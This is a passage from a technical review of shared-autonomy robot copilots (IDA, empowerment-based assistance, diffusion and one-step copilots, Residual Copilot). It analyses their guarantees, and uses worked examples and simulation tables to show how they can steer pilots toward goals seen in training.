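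The rule needs no setting for the amount of assistance. If the value estimates are correct and the pilot's goal is on the list, the system will never replace the pilot's action with one that is worse for that goal. This guarantee does not cover goals missing from the list.

The following small example is derived from the formula and is not a finding that McMahan and colleagues published. A pilot stands at position 0 on a line and can move one unit at a time. The known goals are at 2, 4 and 6, but the pilot wants to reach −3 and commands a step to the left. The copilot proposes a step to the right, as it would if all its demonstrations at this position moved right. One action is better than another for a goal if it leaves the pilot closer to that goal.

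| Goal | Distance after the copilot's step to 1 | Distance after the pilot's step to −1 | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | +1 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | +1 |
| −3, if added | 4 | 2 | −1 |

With the three known goals, A is 3/3 = 1, and IDA overrides the pilot. Adding a goal at −3 changes A to (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and IDA no longer overrides the pilot.

Without that fourth goal, the pilot gets trapped between positions 1 and 2. At 1, a step right is still better for every known goal, so the system overrides the pilot and moves them to 2. There, steps left and right are equally good for the goal at 2, so A drops to 2/3 and the pilot can step back to 1. The system then overrides the next command, and the cycle repeats for as long as the pilot pushes left.

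The strength of the steering depends on the copilot's proposal. If the copilot had halved the pilot's step to the left, it would still override the pilot, because half a step in the wrong direction is better than a whole one for all three goals. The pilot would then reach −3 at half speed.

A single goal that favors the pilot's action prevents an override, even if 99 others count against it, so the list does not have to include the pilot's exact goal. With known goals at −10, 2, 4 and 6, the pilot could travel to −3 without interference. If the goal at −10 were at −1 instead, the pilot could get only as far as −2, where all four goals would favor turning back.

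The same reasoning applies on a flat surface if value depends only on distance and the steps are small. The copilot's step can be better than the pilot's for every goal only if all the goals lie on one side of a line through the pilot's position. A pilot surrounded by known goals can therefore head for any point between them, even one that is not a known goal. The copilot can steer the pilot once the pilot leaves the area that the known goals enclose.

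### What Theorem 1 guarantees

McMahan and colleagues prove a theorem about the expected total reward J of three ways of flying: the pilot alone (J_p), the diffusion copilot acting at every step (J_c), and IDA, which switches between them (J_I). Theorem 1 has two cases:

- If the pilot's actions are close to the best available according to the expert's values, then J_I ≥ J_p.
- If the pilot's actions are close to the worst available, then J_I ≥ J_c.

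IDA should not make a very good pilot worse, and with a very bad pilot it should do at least as well as the copilot.

The proof depends on the pilot's goal being in the goal space. If it is, the system has almost no reason to override a nearly perfect pilot. The pilot in the example above would reach −3 in three steps without help but never arrives with IDA. The first case of the theorem does not apply to this pilot, because −3 is not in the goal space.

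The second case can fail even with known goals. To prove it, McMahan and colleagues assume that when IDA does not override, the pilot's action is at least as good as the copilot's for the pilot's goal. The rule guarantees this only for some goal in the list, which may not be the pilot's. Suppose the list is 2, 4, 6 and −3, and the pilot wants to reach 4 but keeps steering left by mistake. At position 0, moving left is the worst action for the pilot's goal. But it is a good action for the goal at −3, so A is 0.5 and IDA does not override, while a copilot that always moved right would have reached 4. The second case holds only if the pilot's actions are bad for every goal in the list.

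Both results come from more general bounds, one of which is

J_I ≥ J_p − β · R · (γ / (1 − γ))² · D

In this formula, β measures how often the system intervenes, R is the range of possible rewards at one step, D is the average difference between the pilot's and the copilot's choices, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. This γ is unrelated to the forward diffusion ratio, which has the same symbol. The matching bound for J_c has 1 − β in place of β. Theorem 1 follows by letting β go to 0 for a good pilot and to 1 for a bad one.

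For pilots who are neither nearly perfect nor as bad as possible, the bounds guarantee very little. With γ = 0.99, the squared term is 9,801. If R is 1, no two ways of flying can differ by more than 100 in total reward. With β = 0.1 and D = 0.5, the amount subtracted from J_p is about 490, so the bound would allow IDA to perform as badly as possible. That amount would fall to 1 only if β were about 0.0002, or roughly one intervention in 5,000 steps. Most novices fall between the two extremes, so the evidence that IDA helps them has to come from experiments.

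### Widening the list of goals

Adding goals to the list gives pilots with unusual aims more freedom, but it also takes help away from pilots who make mistakes, as adding the goal at −3 did. If the list is wide enough, IDA intervenes only when an action is bad for practically any purpose, such as tipping the spacecraft over. It then works much like Schaff and Walter's constraint, without a designer having to specify it.

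McMahan and colleagues also built a version for when the goal space is unknown. It treats the positions the machine could reach next as goals. In the example on the line, these "faux goals" would lie on both sides of the pilot, and the pilot could walk to −3 without an override. In simulation, this version roughly matched capable pilots flying alone and improved the results of noisy ones.

Faux goals replace the list of goals, but the system still needs a value function to estimate how good an action is for a goal that may not have appeared in training. McMahan and colleagues found that their value function performed poorly in unfamiliar states unless they randomized the starting position during training. A wrong estimate can make the copilot override the pilot when a correct one would not, or fail to override when the pilot needs it.

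The expert's values also rest on the assumption that an expert takes over after the current action. IDA therefore tolerates a dive more than a copilot trained with novices would, because an expert could pull out of it. This helps a skilled pilot with an unusual plan, but a novice may get no help until even an expert would struggle to recover.

### Maximizing the pilot's options

A different approach is to avoid goals altogether and help the person keep as many possibilities open as they can. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, based their assistant on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Formally, the empowerment of a state s is

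E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

where A is a sequence of actions, S_T is the state after T steps, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions tells an observer about the final state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If actions have predictable results, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach in T steps. A person shut in a cell has an empowerment of log 1, or 0. If removing an obstacle lets the person reach eight positions, it rises to log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

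Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors and opens them for a person without guessing where the person wants to go. It opens two of the doors. It leaves the third closed because the person could not fit through it, and the fourth because it leads to the same place as one of the open doors.

They added this measure to an ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c · E(s)

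The weight c sets how much the person's options count relative to general requirements such as avoiding collisions. Computing empowerment exactly is too slow for real-time use, so the assistant simulates a handful of random action sequences and uses the variance of the final states as a rough substitute. If a person could end up only at −5 or 5, the variance would be 25, while eleven evenly spaced positions from −5 to 5 have a variance of 10. The two distant positions therefore score higher, although the eleven positions offer many more choices and are much more likely to include the one the person wants.

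Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference in a simulated grid, where blocks trapped a person and an assistant could move them. With the person in the center, surrounded by four blocks, they ran 100 trials of each method:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 2.57 |
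| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The failures of goal inference resemble the trap in the IDA example. The assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further information, and neither moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this, but people needed almost twice as many steps with it as with correct goal inference. McMahan and colleagues describe empowerment as typically weaker than methods that infer the goal, because the assistant does not directly help the person reach it. The grid test is not strictly shared autonomy, since the person and the assistant moved separately.

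Du and colleagues tested empowerment for shared autonomy in Lunar Lander. The copilot still received a reward for landing at the intended site, with empowerment as an addition, so the experiment does not show whether empowerment helps with goals absent from training. When empowerment was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Reaching a goal often means giving up options. A craft in the air can go to many places, but one on the ground can go almost nowhere, so a copilot that maximizes options would tend to prevent every landing.

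*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives a similar warning with the example of a couple who have fewer choices of vacation after deciding to have a child. It also proves that higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for a person's average reward if their possible goals are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable, and the assistant looks far enough ahead. Because the average covers all those goals, an assistant could make most of them easier to reach and one of them impossible without violating the guarantee, so a pilot with an unusual goal cannot rely on it.

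In the same work, Du and colleagues' method did worse than a random assistant when the grid had more blocks. The replacement method measures how much influence people have when they act normally, instead of the most they could have. This is easier to estimate and did better in simulation, though the researchers did not test it with real people. But it ties the assistant to the behavior observed in training and gives little weight to possibilities the person never tried to use. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to an assistant that writes only the predictable parts of a text or program and leaves the other decisions to the user.

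## Simulations in which the goal is hidden but familiar

The calculations above predict that a copilot can pull a pilot toward common behavior. Simulations can measure how often this happens, at least for goals that the training data cover. In Yoneda and colleagues' tests, the pilot knows the goal and the copilot does not, but the copilot was trained on demonstrations that include successful attempts at the same kind of goal.

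### How the tests work

The researchers paired each task's copilot with surrogate pilots whose goals came from the same set as those in the demonstrations. Each reported rate covers 300 episodes, 10 for each of 30 random seeds, so a rate near 75 percent has a sampling margin of about plus or minus 5 percentage points.

Besides their noisy and laggy pilots, Yoneda and colleagues tested an inactive pilot that always commands zero, a random pilot whose commands are unrelated to the goal, and the expert itself. The inactive and random pilots show what the copilot does without guidance, and the expert shows how much assistance hurts the performance of a pilot who doesn't need it.

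This design can show whether a copilot takes a pilot to the wrong one of several known goals, but not what happens when the pilot's goal is not among them.

### More assistance helps up to a point

In the simplest task, 2D Control, the pilot pushes a point across an open space toward a goal at the lower left or the lower right. The demonstrations include both goals, but the pilot always wants the left one. In ten sample runs without a copilot, the pilot arrived twice and ran out of time eight times. As the researchers raised the forward diffusion ratio γ, the pilot began to reach the left goal in most runs, and the paths became smoother. Near γ = 1, the runs no longer timed out, but they split evenly between the two goals.

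Success in the two spacecraft tasks also rose, peaked and fell as γ increased. The peak was at about 0.4.

| Task and pilot | Success alone | Success at γ = 0.4 | Success at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, noisy | 20.7% | 68.0% | 29.0% |
| Lunar Lander, laggy | 21.3% | 75.0% | 26.3% |
| Lunar Lander, expert | 77.7% | 78.7% | 29.3% |
| Lunar Lander, inactive | 0.0% | 27.0% | 28.0% |
| Lunar Reacher, noisy | 14.3% | 45.3% | 30.7% |
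| Lunar Reacher, laggy | 30.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Lunar Reacher, expert | 49.3% | 55.0% | 28.7% |
| Lunar Reacher, inactive | 0.0% | 19.7% | 31.0% |

At γ = 1, noise has replaced almost all of the pilot's command, so the expert does no better than the pilot that does nothing. In Lunar Lander, the copilot alone lands at the right site in a little over a quarter of episodes, and the laggy pilot alone succeeds in about a fifth. Together they succeed in 75 percent, so the copilot must be getting information about the landing site from the pilot's flawed commands. This is the best evidence in the study that a copilot can help a pilot reach a goal that the copilot was not given.

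The pilot's information adds less in Lunar Reacher. The laggy pilot and the copilot each succeed in about 31 percent of episodes alone and in 55 percent together. The expert that produced the demonstrations reached the target in 49 percent of episodes alone and did better with the copilot. Yoneda and colleagues attribute such improvements to training the copilot only on episodes in which the expert succeeded.

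More assistance usually also meant fewer crashes. In Lunar Lander, the laggy pilot's rate of crashing or leaving the area fell from 76.7 percent to 9.7 percent at γ = 0.4. In Lunar Reacher, the expert's rate fell from 44.0 percent alone to 31.7 percent at γ = 0.4, but rose to 50.0 percent at γ = 1. Yoneda and colleagues think this is probably because many demonstrations fly straight at a target near the edge of the screen, so a craft that copies them and misses the target continues out of the area. Copying the demonstrations is therefore safe only if the copilot is also heading for the right place.

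The main results use the γ values at which the same pilots did best, so they show what a well-tuned copilot can do. In Lunar Lander, the best γ stayed near 0.4 as the researchers made the noisy and laggy pilots better or worse, which suggests that designers don't need to tune γ to each user's skill. But designers can find the best γ only by testing pilots on goals they have thought of. A pilot with an unfamiliar goal might do best with much less assistance, or with none.

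### Right zone, wrong zone or no zone

Block pushing is the most informative of these tasks because it has only two destinations, so wrong-goal outcomes can be counted. Yoneda and colleagues published the share of episodes in which the block reached the correct zone and the share that timed out. The remaining episodes ended in the wrong zone. The pilots always wanted the same zone. The noisy and laggy pilots made errors in 60 percent of steps, and the copilot used γ = 0.2.

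| Pilot | Correct zone, alone | Correct zone, with copilot | Wrong zone, with copilot | Timed out, with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 62.3% | 75.7% | 4.3% | 20.0% |
| Laggy | 42.0% | 74.3% | 4.3% | 21.3% |
| Expert | 99.0% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 68.0% |
| Inactive | 0.0% | 40.7% | 52.7% | 6.7% |

Without the copilot, the noisy pilot had one wrong-zone outcome in 300 episodes and the other pilots had none. With the copilot, the noisy and laggy pilots each had 13. These pilots never aimed at the wrong zone, so nearly all of those outcomes count as steering. A few pilot errors probably moved the block toward the wrong zone, and the copilot then completed the push as in the demonstrations.

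The copilot increased correct outcomes more than wrong ones for both pilots. For the noisy pilot, it reduced timeouts by about 17 percentage points, adding about 13 points to the correct zone and 4 to the wrong one. For the laggy pilot, it added about 32 points to the correct zone and 4 to the wrong one. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong outcome is, since a user can try again after a timeout but may be unable to undo a push into the wrong place.

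At this low setting, the copilot slowed the expert but never took it to the wrong zone. The expert succeeded in 284 episodes, down from 297 without the copilot, and all 16 failures were timeouts. A competent pilot's commands were apparently clear enough at every step to keep the block on the correct side. Raising γ to 1 reduced the same expert's success to 51 percent of episodes and sent it to the wrong zone in about 43 percent.

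The copilot took the block to one of the zones in 93 percent of the inactive pilot's episodes but only 32 percent of the random pilot's. At γ = 0.2 the copilot preserves most of each command, so random movements disrupted the push, while an inactive pilot offered no resistance. The random pilot is the closest this study comes to a pilot whose commands suit neither zone, and the copilot still delivered the block to a zone in about a third of its episodes. But a person with a third destination in mind would push steadily toward it and react when the block went elsewhere. The task has no third destination, so someone who wanted to leave the block in the middle of the table could only let the episode time out.

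Wrong-goal outcomes are harder to count in the spacecraft tasks. Yoneda and colleagues classify an episode as "float" if the craft neither crashes nor leaves the area but fails to complete the task in time. In Lunar Lander, this category would include both a craft that hovers and one that lands gently at the wrong site. The laggy pilot's float rate rose from 2 percent without the copilot to about 15 percent with it, and the expert's reached about 55 percent at γ = 1. Yoneda and colleagues attribute the drop in success at high γ to the copilot landing as the demonstrations did, regardless of where the pilot wanted to go. That explanation agrees with the block-pushing results, but the float rate alone cannot confirm it.

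### Intervening only when the pilot's action is worse

McMahan and colleagues ran a similar test in Lunar Lander, with the landing site in one of nine positions. They compared IDA, which overrides the pilot only when the copilot's action is better for every known goal, with a diffusion copilot that changes every command. They tried both arrangements with a simpler copilot, an ordinary neural network. They also tested an earlier method by Tan and colleagues that trains the copilot with a penalty for intervening.

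| Assistance | Expert | Noisy pilot | Laggy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21% | 61% |
| Diffusion copilot, always on | 93.3% | 75% | 92% |
| Diffusion copilot, selective (IDA) | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Simple network, always on | 92% | 54% | 85% |
| Simple network, selective | 99% | 83% | 96% |
| Simple network, penalty for intervening | 100% | 58% | 76% |

The always-on diffusion copilot lowered the expert's success rate by 6.7 percentage points, and selective intervention removed that drop. Crashes account for only 0.3 points of it. The rest came from episodes that timed out or ended with a landing outside the flags, which the published simulation rates don't separate. The problem was larger for the noisy pilot. With the always-on copilot, 22 percent of its episodes ended in neither a crash nor a successful landing, compared with about 14 percent under IDA.

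Selective intervention mattered more than the type of copilot. With the simple network, it raised the noisy pilot's success from 54 to 83 percent, the same rate as with the diffusion copilot. One likely reason is that the noisy pilot takes good actions most of the time, and an always-on copilot changes those actions too.

McMahan and colleagues could check this because they knew at each step whether the surrogate pilot was acting as an expert or making an error. The system intervened more often during errors. In one example the pilot fired the main engine at an angle that would have flipped the craft, and the copilot used the side thrusters to level it. In another, the copilot increased the thrust just before touchdown to soften the landing. Both corrections would help a pilot heading for any of the nine sites.

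The comparison doesn't show how the always-on copilot would have done at its best. McMahan and colleagues ran it at γ = 0.2, which they describe as the best setting in Yoneda and colleagues' work, but that was the setting for block pushing. The setting for Lunar Lander was 0.4. More assistance might have helped the noisy pilot and hurt the expert further. Yoneda and colleagues' own expert did no worse at 0.4, but it succeeded in only 78 percent of episodes alone and so had more room to improve.

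Second, the pilot always wants to land at one of the nine sites, a condition that IDA's guarantee depends on. The simulations do not include a pilot who wants to land at a tenth site or not to land at all.

### Taking the randomness out

Sun and colleagues' one-step copilot does not add the fresh noise that can send a pilot to the wrong goal by chance. They built it to improve on an earlier diffusion copilot, which Sun and Walter had also worked on.

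They tested both copilots with four surrogate pilots, over 10 seeds of 30 episodes each. Two were the familiar laggy and noisy pilots. The third, the "noised" pilot, added a random amount to every expert command, and the fourth, the slow pilot, weakened the expert's commands. The copilots trained on 200,000 recorded steps, compared with 10 million in Yoneda and colleagues' spacecraft tasks.

In Lunar Lander, the one-step copilot raised the noisy pilot's success rate from 26.0 to 85.0 percent, while the older copilot raised it to 55.7 percent. The noised pilot succeeded 16.7 percent of the time alone, 94.3 percent with the one-step copilot, and 73.7 percent with the older one. But the older copilot worked better for the slow pilot, with a success rate of 92.7 percent against 80.3 percent for the one-step copilot. The one-step copilot took 1 to 2 milliseconds per action, while the older one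 took 10 to 19.

The difference was larger in a simulated task in which a robot arm had to plug a charger into a socket with half a millimeter of clearance. Pilots alone succeeded in 17 to 32 percent of episodes. With the older copilot they never succeeded, although Sun and colleagues tried ten noise schedules. The one-step copilot raised the noised pilot's success rate from 31.7 to 70.0 percent and helped the others less. A copilot can therefore make a familiar task impossible when its corrections are too coarse, even if there is no other goal to steer the pilot toward.

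These results are better evidence of error correction than of goal recognition. The charger task has only one socket, so the copilot cannot fail by choosing the wrong one. For Lunar Lander, Sun and colleagues describe the landing pad as fixed in one passage, but in another they describe its location as information given only to the pilot. If the pad never moved, the copilot could have learned where to land from the demonstrations alone, and a high success rate would then be little evidence that it followed the pilot.

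They report that the success rate of their variant that also predicts the next state stays flat when they raise the assistance past the best setting, and they take this as evidence that the variant preserves the pilot's intent. In Lunar Lander, a fixed pad would also explain the flat success rate. Their peg-insertion task provides better evidence because the box with the hole moves between episodes, so a copilot that ignored the pilot would often miss it. But predicting the next state did not always help. In peg insertion with the slow pilot, the variant succeeded 35.0 percent of the time, compared with 59.7 percent for the version without the prediction.

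Their clearest test with several possible goals used a real robot arm. People moved a cup of beans past obstacles to each of three known targets, in an order they chose, and any spill counted as a failure. Success rose from 53.3 percent without assistance to 83.3 percent with the copilot, and average time fell from 59.9 to 39.6 seconds. The researchers did not report how often the cup went toward the wrong target.

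Sun and colleagues also argue that their mapping always picks the expert action nearest to the pilot's command. Their proof instead gives a weighted average of the demonstrated actions, in which an action counts for more the closer it is to the command and the more often experts took it. An action that experts took often can therefore outweigh one that is closer to the command.

Suppose experts' commands cluster around −1 (left) and +1 (right), as in the earlier two-cluster example, and nine out of ten demonstrations are on the left. When the command is a single number, an ideal one-step mapping keeps commands in order, so the lowest nine-tenths of noisy commands go to the left cluster. At a noise level equivalent to keeping 80 percent of the signal variance, the dividing line is at about 0.24 instead of 0. A pilot who commands 0.2 is closer to the right cluster, but the copilot turns the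 command into about −0.72 every time. The older copilot would send the same command to the right about 44 percent of the time.

Removing the randomness therefore makes the copilot more predictable, but it can also make it steer more consistently toward common behavior. For a pilot with a rare goal, this could be worse than occasional jumps, because the pilot's commands would never get through until they were strong enough to cross the threshold. But a person could learn where that threshold is, which is impossible when the result changes at random.

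Sun and colleagues recognize a trade-off in the choice of demonstrations, but their simulations do not measure it. A copilot trained only on clean expert recordings may reject a pilot's safe but unconventional movements. With more varied recordings, it would permit more of these movements but have more difficulty telling skilled behavior from harmless experimentation.

### Using the pilot's earlier commands

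The copilots above receive only the current state and command, so they cannot distinguish a slip from a deliberate movement. *DiSCo* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the pilot's past actions, and plans a sequence of actions consistent with what the pilot has already done.

*DiSCo* starts the diffusion process from the pilot's inputs and also uses inpainting, an image-editing technique in which a model keeps the known part of a picture fixed and generates the missing part to match. In *DiSCo*, the known part comes from the pilot, and the model generates the rest of the sequence using patterns learned from expert demonstrations.

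A history of commands should make it easier to choose between known goals. Suppose a pilot's command is correct 70 percent of the time and otherwise points toward the wrong one of two goals. A copilot that uses only the latest command will be misled 30 percent of the time. If it follows the majority of the last nine commands, and the errors are independent, it will be misled about 10 percent of the time. The history would help less with a laggy pilot, which repeats its errors, because nine commands might contain only one or two separate decisions.

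A longer history gives the copilot better evidence of the pilot's goal but does not add new behavior to the demonstrations. If someone tries to push a block to a third place on the table, nine consistent commands are much better evidence of that goal than one. But a model trained only on pushes into two zones has no demonstrated sequence that ends in the third place, so it may continue the pilot's movement for a short distance and then turn toward one of the zones. The history would be most useful here if the copilot also measured how poorly the pilot's commands matched every demonstrated sequence, and reduced its assistance when the mismatch persisted.

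## Simulations with goals, tasks or pilots kept out of training

In the simulations described so far, the training data covered the pilot's goals. To see how a copilot handles other goals, researchers have to keep something out of training and then test the copilot on it. A few have withheld target positions. More often they have withheld a type of pilot, which doesn't necessarily test unfamiliar goals, because a new type of pilot may still want to land in a familiar place.

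### Reacher targets absent from the value function's training

McMahan and colleagues ran the most direct simulated test of held-out goals. In Reacher, where the pilot moves the fingertip of a two-jointed arm to one target after another, they compared three versions of IDA, the system that overrides the pilot only when the copilot's action is better for every known goal:

- The standard version knows the goal space, both when its value function is learning and when it compares two actions.
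- The faux-goal version does not know the goal space when it compares actions. It treats the positions the arm could reach next as the possible goals.
- The five-target version has a value function that trained with targets at only five locations. It then has to judge actions for targets elsewhere.

The researchers placed the test targets anywhere within the arm's reach, along a line in front of the arm, or in the upper right quarter of the workspace. The table gives targets hit per minute.

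| Targets | Pilot | Alone | Always-on diffusion copilot | Standard IDA | IDA, faux goals | IDA, five training targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | Expert | 18.8 | 0 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Anywhere | Noisy | 1.6 | 0 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Anywhere | Laggy | 8.5 | 0 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| On a line | Expert | 17.7 | 0 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 18.5 |
| On a line | Noisy | 2.07 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
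| On a line | Laggy | 8.94 | 0 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| One quarter | Expert | 19.05 | 0 | 19.7 | 18.5 | 17.9 |
| One quarter | Noisy | 2.07 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| One quarter | Laggy | 8.38 | 0.03 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 8.7 |

With targets anywhere, standard IDA added 1.7 hits per minute to the noisy pilot's score, and the five-target version added 0.8, about half as much. The five-target version kept about 60 percent of standard IDA's gain with targets on the line and about half with targets in the quarter. All of these gains are small compared with the expert's performance. The five-target version raised the noisy pilot to 2.4 hits per minute, closing only about 5 percent of the gap to the expert.

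The expert's results are the better check for whether the system steers users toward its training locations. If the five-target value function had favored movements toward those locations, the system would have overridden an expert who was heading elsewhere, and the hit rate would have dropped sharply. The expert's hit rate went from 18.8 to 18.5 with targets anywhere, rose on the line, and fell by 6 percent in the quarter. The table has no margins of error, so the drop in the quarter could be chance or mild steering, but strong steering is unlikely. The laggy pilot's rate hardly changed. McMahan and colleagues explain that delayed commands slow a reach without spoiling it, which leaves the system little to correct.

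The always-on diffusion copilot reduced even the expert's score to zero. McMahan and colleagues suggest that it may not have been able to infer the exact target from the pilot's commands. They ran it only at a forward diffusion ratio of 0.2, which lowered the expert's score in Yoneda and colleagues' block-pushing task by about 4 percentage points. Small random changes probably do more damage in Reacher, where a fingertip has to stop at a precise point, so a lower ratio might have worked better. Beating this copilot is therefore weak evidence for IDA, and the unassisted pilot is a more useful comparison.

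IDA used the same kind of diffusion copilot and still doubled the noisy pilot's hit rate, because almost any sensible movement is better than a random one. Some of the gain carried over to new targets because it came from removing mistakes.

### What the Reacher test kept familiar

McMahan and colleagues state that they trained the value function on five targets, but they don't say in the main text or appendix whether they did the same for the diffusion copilot. In their usual procedure, one expert program supplies both the value estimates and the copilot's demonstrations. The copilot therefore trained on demonstrations of only five targets if they repeated this procedure with the five-target expert, but on reaches to every part of the workspace if they reused the copilot from the main test.

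The difference matters because the copilot proposes the actions and the value function only accepts or rejects them. If only the value function's training targets were restricted, the test shows that the decision about when to intervene can carry over to new targets when the copilot has already been trained to move toward them. If both were restricted, the test was harder, because the copilot could have proposed moving toward a training target and the value function could have made the same error by approving it. The description of the five-target version mentions only the value function, so the cautious reading is that the copilot was trained on all the targets.

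The five-target version also had the advantage of information about the goal space during use. McMahan and colleagues describe it as lacking that information during training, and the faux-goal version as lacking it during use. They report no version that lacked it at both stages, as a system would if a user wanted something its designers never thought of.

Another of their experiments used 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 possible targets. IDA beat the noisy pilot alone in every case and kept the laggy pilot's performance, with a slight decline as the number of targets grew, as the override rule predicts. But the pilot's target was always one of the listed positions, so the experiment tested the effect of the list's length, not of a target missing from it.

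McMahan and colleagues conclude that IDA is robust even when the true goal space is unknown. The expert pilot's results support this in the sense that IDA doesn't make a pilot worse. The evidence that it still helps is weaker, since about half of the noisy pilot's gain disappeared. Every test target was also a point for the same arm to touch.

### Unfamiliar pilots in Lunar Lander and drone flight

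Schaff and Walter tested whether a copilot can help a pilot unlike the one it trained with. For each of two simulated vehicles, they trained one copilot with a laggy pilot, one with a noisy pilot, and one with a set of programs that imitated novice players. They then paired every copilot with every pilot for 1,000 episodes. Here the laggy pilot repeated its previous action with probability 0.8, and the noisy pilot acted at random half the time. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the crash rate, which counts flying out of the area as a crash.

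| Vehicle | Copilot trained with | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitation pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | No copilot | 38.9% / 56.7% | 19.9% / 79.4% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Lunar Lander | Laggy pilot | 55.2% / 39.7% | 49.3% / 49.5% | 0.9% / 98.8% |
| Lunar Lander | Noisy pilot | 82.8% / 7.3% | 86.6% / 3.6% | 14.7% / 48.1% |
| Lunar Lander | Imitation pilots | 62.4% / 29.3% | 60.2% / 16.1% | 0.3% / 1.5% |
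| Drone | No copilot | 67.6% / 23.4% | 77.2% / 21.2% | 1.8% / 90.0% |
| Drone | Laggy pilot | 6.0% / 0.8% | 0.8% / 7.5% | 0.5% / 18.3% |
| Drone | Noisy pilot | 70.0% / 20.2% | 91.7% / 0.2% | 0.4% / 75.8% |
| Drone | Imitation pilots | 68.6% / 20.0% | 86.8% / 0.2% | 0.3% / 0.1% |

Training with a particular kind of pilot did not always produce the best copilot for that pilot. In Lunar Lander, the laggy pilot succeeded 82.8 percent of the time with the copilot trained with a noisy pilot, but only 55.2 percent of the time with the copilot trained with a laggy one. Schaff and Walter think that random actions take the vehicle into more varied situations, so the copilot learns to recover from more of them.

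Some mismatches between the training pilot and the test pilot removed nearly all of the copilot's help. With the Lunar Lander copilot trained with a laggy pilot, the imitation pilot still crashed in 98.8 percent of episodes. Only the copilot trained with imitation pilots prevented almost all of those crashes. In early experiments, training on a mixture of all three pilots helped the laggy and noisy pilots slightly, but the imitation pilot crashed much more often.

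The imitation pilot also shows that a copilot can prevent crashes without helping the pilot reach a goal. With its matching copilot, its crash rate in Lunar Lander fell from 99.6 to 1.5 percent, but its success rate stayed at 0.3 percent, so about 98 percent of episodes ended with neither a crash nor a successful landing. The pilot, which imitated novices, flew very poorly even without the copilot. A test that used only this pilot therefore could not show whether the copilot prevented it from reaching a new goal or the pilot would have failed to reach it anyway.

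An overly strong copilot also hurt the performance of a pilot it had not trained with. The drone copilot trained with a laggy pilot cut the noisy pilot's success from 77.2 to 0.8 percent. The noisy pilot succeeded often enough alone for this loss to be visible. Schaff and Walter did not include an unimpaired expert in these tests, so the results don't show how much each copilot would hinder someone who needed no help.

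None of these tests changed the task between training and testing, so they measure robustness to new pilots and bear only indirectly on new goals. The two are related because a person with an unfamiliar goal also gives commands that the training pilots would not have given in the same situation, and a copilot that treats unfamiliar commands as errors could fail in both cases. But success with a new pilot does not show what happens when a skilled pilot deliberately flies somewhere new, which Schaff and Walter examined only in their trials with people.

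### Unfamiliar pilots in precise assembly

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* extends this kind of cross-test to three assembly tasks in which a robot arm meshes gears, inserts a peg or threads a nut. Its system, the Residual Copilot, adds a correction to the pilot's command.

The copilot trains with a simple program called the kNN pilot (short for "k nearest neighbors"), built from less than five minutes of human teleoperation. The program finds recorded moments when the robot's hand was in a similar position, picks one of the closest at random, and replays the 5 to 15 commands that followed. The researchers add random disturbances so that the copilot also experiences situations outside the recordings.

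They then tested the copilot in simulation with four other pilots, running 1,000 trials for each combination. The pilots were a neural network that imitated human teleoperation, a near-optimal expert, a laggy version of that expert, and a noisy version. Each cell shows average progress without the copilot, then with it, where 1 means a completed task.

| Test pilot | Gear meshing | Peg insertion | Nut threading |
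|---|---|---|---|
| kNN pilot, used in training | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 0.99 | 0.16 → 0.81 |
| Imitation network | 0.84 → 0.97 | 0.71 → 0.83 | 0.03 → 0.21 |
| Noisy expert | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.24 → 0.69 |
| Laggy expert | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.49 → 0.65 |
| Expert | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.74 |

The copilot improved every pilot's progress in nut threading, where precise rotation matters most, but it helped the imitation network much less than the kNN pilot. It hindered the expert in peg insertion, and the published scale makes this loss look smaller than it is. For gears and pegs, progress falls from 1 to 0 as the average distance from the finished position grows from 0 to 15 centimeters. The expert's drop from 0.99 to 0.93 thus means that the average distance grew from 1.5 to 10.5 millimeters, while a successful insertion in training required an error below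 2.5 millimeters. Some trials may have failed completely while most succeeded, but the average doesn't show whether this happened.

Three of the four new pilots were also not entirely new to the Residual Copilot, because they were based on its own runs. The researchers trained the expert network on 2,000 successful runs that the copilot had produced, then derived the laggy and noisy pilots from it. The imitation network had no such connection, so it is the stricter test.

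The same experiments include a diffusion copilot trained on the expert's demonstrations. In nut threading, it reduced the expert's progress from 0.61 to 0.28. The pilot and copilot had learned from the same successful runs, so an unfamiliar goal cannot explain the drop. Changing commands one at a time can evidently disrupt a precise movement even when the pilot is doing what the demonstrations show.

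These tests used the same tasks and the same gear, peg and nut as training, although the parts' starting positions varied. The copilot also observed the held part's position relative to the fixed part, and each task had one correct place for the held part. The pilot's goal was therefore easy to infer without the pilot's commands.

### New layouts and instructions for pretrained robot policies

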